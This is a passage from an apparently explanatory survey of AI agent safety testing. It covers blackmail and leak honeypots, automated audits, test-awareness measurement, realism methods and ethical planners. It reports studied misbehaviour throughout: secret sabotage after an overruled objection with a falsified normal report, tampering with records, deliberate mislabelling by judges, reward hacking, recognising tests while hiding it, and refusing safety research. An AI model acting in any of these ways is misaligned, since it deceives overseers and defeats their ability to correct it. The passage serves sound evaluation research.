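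The team varied two sources of pressure. One was the threat of replacement, and the other was a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. A separate scenario tested whether the model would leak confidential defence blueprints to a supposed rival company that shared its goal, even though its own job was safe. The table shows results for eight of the models:

| Model | Blackmail, with both pressures | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
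|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When neither pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked a document. The pressures therefore caused the behaviour, since access to secrets alone was not enough. But the rates depended heavily on the details. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero when the team removed the goal conflict, and a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from zero to 12%.

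The high rates also depend on the options the team removed. They wrote the emails to suggest that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. Blackmail then looked like the only way for the model to protect its goal. This made the models easier to compare, because misbehaviour would mostly take the same form. However, Claude Opus 4's 96% rate comes from a test in which the model could apparently choose only between harm and failure. Anthropic reports that the models preferred ethical routes when they had them.

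The team had also revised its prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave. The high rates in other companies' models are more striking because nobody had tuned the scenario to them. The tuning also makes the table a poor ranking of developers, since similar revisions aimed at GPT-4o might have produced a scenario in which it did badly.

When instructed in the prompt not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often but still did so in 37% of runs.

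### One model plays everyone else

In automated auditing, one language model, the auditor, plays the people and simulates the tools that another model, the target, interacts with. Unlike a fixed set of emails, the auditor can respond to what the target does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up the blackmail study in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* using Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for such audits.

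A researcher first writes a seed, which describes the scenario and how its characters should behave. The auditor then gives the target, the agent being tested, its instructions and a task. The auditor writes the contents of any file the target opens and replies in character to any message the target sends, so the test is closed-loop. After the auditor ends the run, a judge classifies the transcript. Testing a new scenario requires only a new seed.

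The wording of the seed matters. One scenario tested whether an agent would leak confidential information from a fictional AI company, and its seed forbade the auditor from suggesting the leak. If a simulated colleague had proposed it, the run might have shown only that the agent follows suggestions.

The auditor also has to keep the simulated world consistent. If the refund agent sends $40, the balance must fall by $40, the transfer must appear in the log, and both changes must still be there an hour later. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do this. They gave seven models the exact state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and the system's new state, and the team compared these predictions with the results of running the code. The benchmark has 400 such cases from 167 environments.

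The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call should change nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it should change something. Overall accuracy was between 32.5% and 42.3%. A simulator that gets 23% of updates right has about a 1% chance of getting three in a row right, if its errors are independent.

When the models got the state wrong, their reply was often still correct. In cases with at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of their failures. This could distort a safety test. For example, the simulated payments system might confirm a refund but fail to record it. The agent would then tell the customer that the money was on its way, and a judge who compared that message with the log would mistake it for a lie.

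These figures are probably worse than testers would see in practice. Liu and colleagues ran the models without their extended reasoning mode and counted a state as wrong if any part of it differed, including clock times that no model could predict. But they also supplied the full state each time, while an auditor in a long run has to work it out from the conversation. Where exact records matter, testers can let ordinary software run the tools and use a language model only to simulate the people.

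### Four failures in summer 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, partly through training described in a later section. Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new failures in 14 newer models from six developers and found four kinds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as an agent at a fictional AI lab, objected to an experiment because it would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. After the project lead overruled the objection, Gemini secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported a normal run. It admitted this only when the lead asked directly what it had changed.

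**Helping with fraud.** In one simulation, a founder closing a start-up asked GPT-5.5 to send investors notices with a final figure that left out $35,000 he had paid himself. The agent sent them despite a lawyer's note in the files advising against it, and later removed the payment from a company record. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run it refused to send the notices, and in a third it warned the investors from the founder's laptop.

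Claude models had to classify whether another model had obeyed its operator. They often deliberately gave the wrong answer because they objected to how the developer would use the correct one.

**Coaching a whistleblower.** Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that a fictional company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. It raised the problem internally, but leadership told it to drop the matter. After the company published the claim, the agent tried to email outside auditors, and the system blocked the message. It then gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted the question she posted to researchers at other companies. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it would not ask her to act.

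In the fraud case, the agent did harm by obeying its user. In the other three, it acted against the people it worked for, sometimes for reasons many readers would share. Lynch and colleagues argue that an agent in this position should object openly or decline to continue, because it may be wrong about the facts and some of these actions cannot be undone.

The team ran each workplace scenario 20 times per model and the labelling task 90 times. They had no reliable automatic judge for coaching, so in that scenario they counted only runs where the model itself sent confidential information outside the company.

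| Model | Secret sabotage | Tampering with records | Leaking information | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 14% |

No model in the table did well on everything. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never tampered with records but gave the most wrong labels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the fewest wrong labels but did worst on sabotage. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have gotten a misleading picture of its model.

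Other models also interfered with the lab's experiment, but they told the team. GPT-5.5 did so in 7 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 10. The interference was still unauthorised, though people can correct a change they know about.

Twenty runs allow only rough estimates. A model that committed sabotage in 11 of 20 runs could have a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, at 95% confidence, and a model that committed none could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. The team also developed the sabotage scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which affected the comparison between models. Newer models have since replaced several of the models in the table.

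### When the judge gives the wrong answer

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge, so the mislabelling result concerns the tests themselves. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some operators wanted help with an experiment designed to distress AI systems, and others wanted help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always no.

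The team gave the judge identical transcripts and changed only what it said about how developers would use the labels. In one version, it said developers would train future models not to behave like those labelled non-compliant, so a correct label would discourage the refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of these calls. In the reversed version, the team said developers would train against the behaviour labelled compliant, and the model's error rate fell to 3.3%. The stated use of the labels therefore caused the difference in error rates.

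A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, depending on the model, but several of the judges then often declined to give a label. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges still gave wrong labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the team had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Other subjects might have the same effect on other judges.

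Auditors can make the same error. When the team asked Petri's auditor to add a label to its report, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. GPT-5.5 judged the workplace scenarios and was also one of the models tested, so a person should check a sample of its verdicts.

Some testers avoid this problem by designing tasks in which a program can recognise the wrongdoing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable ways to cheat to an existing set of coding and command-line tasks. A program can then score the cheating without interpreting what the agent wrote, but it can detect only the forms of cheating that the designers planned for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating and has compared the model's verdicts with examples that people identified. Because the model may still miss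 cases, the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Many workplace tests measure reward hacking rather than blackmail or fraud. An agent is reward hacking when it satisfies the check on a task but defeats the task's purpose. For example, if its manager counts closed requests, the refund agent might close every request without reading it.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results, including those for the Claude models.

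| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best and worst models' scores differ by a factor of almost 80, far more than chance could explain. A model's developer is a poor predictor of its score, since three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes a low score less likely to reflect training on the same scenarios.

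Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. That is a serious failure, but it may be carelessness rather than deception. The score is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A company choosing an agent would need to know which scenario that was.

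### What contrived scenarios can show

Critics object that scenarios like the blackmail test are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Real employees can usually appeal to someone else, and real inboxes don't contain news of a planned shutdown next to evidence of an affair. Anthropic acknowledges much of this, noting that the prompts put many important facts close together, which may have led the models to treat every fact as something they were meant to use. It also calls one of its scenarios, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived".

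These tests are meant to reveal what a model may do under pressure. As in falsification, one clear case of blackmail in a simulation refutes a developer's claim that its model would never blackmail anyone in that simulation, however unusual the situation. Rare situations also become more likely to occur somewhere as companies deploy more agents.

The objection that tests remove ethical options is weaker for models that choose a harmful option even when they don't need it. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a survival game with a forbidden power supply, and told them that using it would take electricity from hospitals and homes. In two of the three versions, the agents began with enough power to survive without it. Some of the 11 models, all now old, used the forbidden supply anyway, while others almost never did. This is only weak evidence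 about agents in an office, because the test was a game with a conspicuous forbidden option.

The objection is much stronger against treating a honeypot result as a failure rate for everyday use. To estimate everyday risk, testers have to multiply the failure rate in a situation by how often that situation arises, as with crash risk.

Suppose the blackmail situation arises in one session in ten million, and the model blackmails someone 96% of the time. Blackmail would then occur about once in 10.4 million sessions. If half of all sessions offer some way to cheat, and the model cheats in 0.8% of those, cheating would occur once in 250 sessions. Cheating would be about 40,000 times as common, even though the 96% score looks far more alarming. Blackmail might still deserve more attention because each case could do more harm.

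Estimating how often agents misbehave in everyday use requires records of real use. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. These rates apply to coding, where agents leave detailed records, and may not hold for customer service.

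Incidents outside the laboratory also suggest that some of the simulated pressures are realistic. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. In both cases, agents harmed an outsider while pursuing a task, much as in the simulated scenarios. Two incidents can't show how often this happens, but they make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a product of the simulation.

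A low rate of misbehaviour in tests may not hold everywhere the agent is used. A model may recognise a test and behave better in it, which the next section examines. Working with other agents can also change its behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% followed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tests one refund agent at a time could therefore measure a cheating rate near 2% and see a much higher one after deploying a team.

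## What happens when an AI suspects that its surroundings are simulated?

A language model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it would in real work, depending on what it suspects. Simulation awareness is a model's belief that the people, services or consequences it encounters are not real. Evaluation awareness is its recognition that someone is testing its behaviour. If the refund agent decides that its customers are invented, it may tick the box for identity checks it hasn't made, since nobody can lose money, but it may carry out every check if it decides that testers are watching for false ticks.

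Simulation awareness therefore tends to make an agent look worse in a test than it would be in deployment, and evaluation awareness tends to make it look better. Suppose an agent falsifies checks in 10% of real sessions, in 40% of test runs where it thinks the customers are invented, and in none where it recognises a test of its honesty. In all other test runs, it behaves as it does in real sessions. If it thinks the customers are invented in 300 of 1,000 runs and recognises the test in another 300, it falsifies checks in 16% of runs. If those numbers are 100 and 500, the rate is 8%. If they are 100 and 300, the two errors cancel and the rate matches the real 10% only by chance.

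AI models often suspect that their surroundings are simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) searched the reasoning of eight models during simulated cybersecurity challenges. UK AISI carried out the study after a security incident during its own testing in July 2026. Most of the models questioned in more than half of their runs whether the internet services they reached were simulated. However, every model except GPT-6 Astra more often stated that the services were real than that they were simulated.

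### How testers measure suspicion

Researchers usually detect this suspicion by having a language model search the reasoning that many models write before they act. This can reveal a suspicion when it might affect a decision. But a model may mention that it could be in a test and then carry on as if the situation were real, so the mention doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

A more serious weakness is that a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. UK AISI compared two successive Claude models, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote the results from an Anthropic report:

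| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model was much better at recognising tests, but a developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

Asking the model after the run has its own problems. The model may not answer honestly, and even an honest answer reveals what it thinks after being asked. That may differ from what it thought when it made its decision, partly because the question itself may create suspicion.

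Testers can also mix records of tests with records of real use and ask a model to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records. Given a random test record and a random real one, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

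Sorting records measures what a model can do when told to look for a test, which is probably more than it does unprompted. The result also depends on the questions, since those that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using one fixed set lowered scores by up to eight percentage points. The source of the real records also affects the result. Every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, so what looks like test detection may partly be a reaction to another model's style.

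Reading a model's internal activity might avoid these problems because it does not depend on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. This result does not establish whether a model recognised any particular prompt as a test.

To check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to signal when it classified its situation as a test, by adding a section sign (§) to its answer, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity. However, the model mostly reacted to exam-style questions. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test but to only 0.2% in agentic misalignment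 scenarios, so the experiment is weaker evidence about honeypots.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its mentions of being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some honeypot scenarios. But Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed such mentions in the reasoning of several open models and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect probably varies with the model and the kind of test.

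Good test results are hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

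### The UK case study

A task can arouse suspicion in itself, such as an unusually convenient chance to commit sabotage. The simulated surroundings can also give a test away, for example through a payments system that forgets a transfer. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, described a way to separate these two causes. Their main tests placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. To check the surroundings alone, the team used ordinary tasks:

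1. They collected records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
2. A language model summarised the task in each record.
3. The team gave these tasks to a model in their simulated set-up, which copied Claude Code's instructions and tools. An auditor model played the user and the tools.
4. They showed the model one real record and one simulated record, and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

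Both sets of records contained the same kinds of task, so the models could not identify the simulated records by the type of work. Most of the Claude models in this comparison did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. However, all the real records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records of its own work, so differences in style may have affected the choices. A model that did worse than chance may also have noticed a difference and misread it.

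The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, and often cited the high stakes in their reasoning. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion does less damage if the same tasks also occur in deployment. A refund agent that suspects a test whenever someone asks for $40,000 would also suspect one when a real customer did so. But the argument fails for tasks that models rarely or never meet in deployment, including many of the most dangerous ones.

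Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A language-model judge flagged a few runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they objected to, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. The study did not measure how much the models' suspicion of being in a simulation affected their behavior, because it did not compare the same scenarios with and without that suspicion. A model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it could have produced the same results.

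### More computing and real software

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tested two ways to make automated audits more realistic, both of which change what the auditor presents to the model under test.

The first method, critique refinement, uses more computation on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts four possible messages or tool replies. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds, the copy compares the four results in a knockout contest, and the audit continues with the winner.

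The other method, DISH, runs the model inside the actual software that developers use for coding agents, such as Claude Code. The instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders are therefore real, but the auditor still controls the content that reaches the model.

To score realism, the team showed another copy of the model under test a complete audit and a record of real use, and asked which was more realistic. If audits were indistinguishable from real use, the copy would pick out the audit as the less realistic one half the time. The table shows how often it did so:

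| Model under test | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 77% |

In a separate set of coding scenarios, DISH reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate from 91% to 79%, but the other four models still identified the audit at least 97% of the time. Combining the two methods worked best for every model, though GPT-5.5 still detected 91% of the combined audits.

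Some of the remaining gap comes from the subject matter, because most audits involve high-stakes situations and the records of real use were mostly everyday conversations. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 50 real Claude Code tasks, much as Souly and colleagues had done. With every method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked out the simulated version more than 80% of the time. The older Claude models in the UK study had performed close to chance. Newer models may be better at detection, although the two studies used different records and questions.

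The models voiced much less suspicion, which could be mistaken for success. In a variant of critique refinement, a score for how strongly Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion fell from 19% of its maximum to under 1%, but the model still picked out the audit in 89% of comparisons.

Greater realism also changed what the audits tested. Ordinary audits often included open harmful requests, while in the realistic ones these were hidden in routine work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with more of the hidden requests, and its score for concerning behaviour rose. GPT-5.5's score fell, largely because the realistic audits no longer provoked the drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that had made up its misbehaviour in ordinary audits. A change in the rate of misbehaviour therefore can't be attributed to reduced suspicion alone.

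Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested longer audits with many branches, using a similar amount of computing. The worst branch of each audit contained more concerning behaviour than critique refinement produced, but these branches were much less realistic. Longer audits may therefore be better for finding faults in a model that ignores signs of a test, while realistic audits may be better for a model that might be behaving well because it has noticed those signs.

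### Replaying real conversations

Testers can start from a real situation instead of making an invented one more convincing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a recent conversation from which a program has removed identifying details, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Everything the model reads before replying comes from real use.

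When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

In deployment, nearly all conversations are real. Suppose one in 1,000 is a test, and a model recognises every test but also mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It would wrongly suspect about 54 real conversations for every actual test, so more than 98% of its suspicions would be wrong. Models probably suspect tests less often when nobody asks whether they are being tested. Still, a model that becomes careless whenever it thinks nothing is real could harm real people, so testers should not dismiss misbehaviour just because the model called its surroundings simulated.

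Replays can also predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In Williams and colleagues' *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate by a factor of about 21, in how often the model used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service.

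Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools' replies. At first, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance, after the simulator was given access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only connections to network services.

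OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found evaluation awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness might.

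Replays also cover only situations similar to past ones, and seldom the rarest. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing with tests designed to provoke rare failures, which models recognise most easily.

### Can realism keep pace with detection?

AI models currently seem better at detecting invented scenarios than testers are at making them realistic. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged ordinary audits more realistic than real conversations in 66% of comparisons. The more capable Sonnet 4.6 did so in 12%, and Opus 4.7 in 3%. Tests that one model mistakes for real conversations may therefore be obvious to its successor.

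Critique refinement may keep up with improving models because its critic is a copy of the model under test, so a model that is better at noticing flaws is also a better critic. Using more computing also improved realism for all four models. But having a copy as the critic gives the model under test some influence over its own tests, and it could give poor advice that keeps them recognisable. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, though they did not investigate it in depth.

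A simulator has to keep hundreds of details consistent over a long run, and a single inconsistency may be enough for the model to recognise the test. Real software and replayed conversations leave fewer details to invent, but they help less with situations that have never occurred, such as the first time an AI agent that handles refunds has a chance to steal a very large sum.

### Training models to behave the same either way

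Testers would not need to hide a test if the model behaved the same whether or not it thought the situation was real. Developers could try to train for this by running each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and rewarding the model only if it acts well in both. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough, because it would also reward a model that falsifies identity checks in both versions.

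Training a model to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test could easily teach it the wrong lesson. If developers penalise the model for mentioning tests, it may stop mentioning them but still recognise them. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately produced a model like this, which rarely wrote about tests but still marked them with a particular sign. Training might also make a model consistent only in scenarios that resemble those it was trained on.

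Some differences in behaviour are also legitimate. In a cybersecurity exercise, a model may attack the practice target because the organisers set it up to be attacked. A more suitable rule would be for the model to treat people and services as real unless someone with authority has said otherwise, and to stay within the permitted task even then.

Testers can also alter a model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Testers could use this method to see behaviour that a model would otherwise hide, but they need access to its internals. Hua and colleagues also knew what difference to look for, because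 they had trained it into the model.

Developers can partly check whether a model behaves consistently by telling it in half of the runs that the situation is a test and in the other half that it is real. This takes many runs if the misbehaviour is rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 2,300 runs of each version. Equal rates would show only that the announcement made no difference. The model may have already recognised the test from other signs and ignored what the testers told it.

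## Can training on simulated moral choices change how an AI behaves?

Whether a model recognises a test would matter less if it behaved well for reasons that also apply in real work. Developers can try to do this by writing an ethical rule into the software or by training the system on many simulated cases. Anyone can inspect a written rule, but it covers only what its writers managed to express. Learned behaviour may extend to situations nobody listed, though it is hard to predict how.

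### A written rule for sharing risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote ethical principles into the part of a self-driving car that chooses its path. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user:

risk = probability of a collision × expected harm

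Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The team used US crash records to convert these changes into harm, with separate formulas for people inside and outside vehicles, and deliberately left out age and gender.

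The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. It may therefore stay behind a cyclist instead of squeezing past. It then scores the remaining paths for progress, comfort and risk. Four principles determine the risk score:

- the average risk to everyone should be low
- the differences in risk between people should be small
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer should be small, even if it is unlikely
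- the risk to people who cause danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, should count somewhat less

Suppose the car is passing a cyclist while another car approaches. The table gives each person's risk in millionths, with equal weights for the first two principles and the other two left out:

| Path | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Cyclist | Average risk | Average difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
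| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Near the centre line | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Over the centre line | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A planner that protected only its own passenger would take the first path, as would one that minimised the average. The equality principle rules out the first path but ranks the third equal to the second, even though the third is worse for two people and better for nobody. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

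Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one and a standard one that ignores risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risks to the car itself were similar. But pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm in simulated accidents with these two planners, which the team attributes to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk estimates. The team did not test the principle about responsibility because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

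A simulation can check whether the planner spreads risk as its formula requires, but not whether the formula is fair. The team weighted the principles equally as an example and wants society to decide the actual weights. The car's sensors also can't detect some morally relevant facts, such as whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing an attacker. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that driving ethics is hard to define objectively and describes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from different road users' perspectives.

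This approach needs measurable quantities such as speed and mass. Honesty towards a customer can't be measured this way, so researchers studying agents that work with language have mostly used labelled cases.

### Text games with moral labels

Early experiments used text adventure games, in which a player types actions such as "open the door" and reads what happens. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) adapted 25 commercial games from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling the events that helped or harmed someone. Each label has a severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The games often awarded points for immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the point-scoring actions in expert solutions.

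The agent used reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action, based on the points the action was likely to lead to. A separate language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, scored how immoral each action was. If the score exceeded a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the action's value. Suppose the agent values stealing a lamp at 6 and asking for it at 4. It would normally steal the lamp, but after the subtraction stealing is worth −4, so it asks.

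Hendrycks and colleagues call this second model an artificial conscience. It works much like the shields described earlier, except that it judges only the wording of an action and doesn't predict its consequences. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action during training. They then repeated both methods with the students' labels in place of the artificial conscience to find out how much its mistakes mattered.

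| Agent | Harm to others (total severity) | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Lower reward, based on the conscience | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lower action value, based on the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Lower reward, based on the students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Lower action value, based on the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

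Lowering the action values reduced harm by 39% with the conscience and by 96% with the students' labels, so most of the harm that remained with the conscience came from its mistakes. Lowering the reward worked less well, even with correct labels, because an action that earns five points is still worth taking after a deduction of 0.5. A fixed penalty for crashes has the same problem.

The agents lost almost no points by behaving better, but they had been earning less than 4% of the available points. Even the experts did a fair amount of harm in finishing the games, though they took few unnecessary immoral actions. An agent skilled enough to finish the games would probably face a much sharper conflict between morality and winning.

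That conflict is easier to see in MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) compares agents that play these games with and without moral guidance. An artificial conscience improved a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour in 10 of 13 categories of harm, but worsened it in the other three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. The conscience's training data did not clearly label white lies and lies of omission as wrong, which may explain the result for deception.

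GPT-4 behaved better in every category except deception when its prompt told it to be good, and it behaved best when the prompt also told it not to care about the game's achievements. Some of these achievements require wrongdoing, such as being very mean to a child.

In both sets of games, the guidance came from outside the agent, so there is little reason to expect the better behaviour to continue without the second model or the extra instructions.

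### Moral rewards in repeated games

Tennant and colleagues (2024), whose work *MoralReason* (2025) reviews, changed the model itself. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. The table shows typical payoffs, along with a utilitarian reward equal to the two players' combined points:

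| Agent | Other player | Agent's points | Other player's points | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
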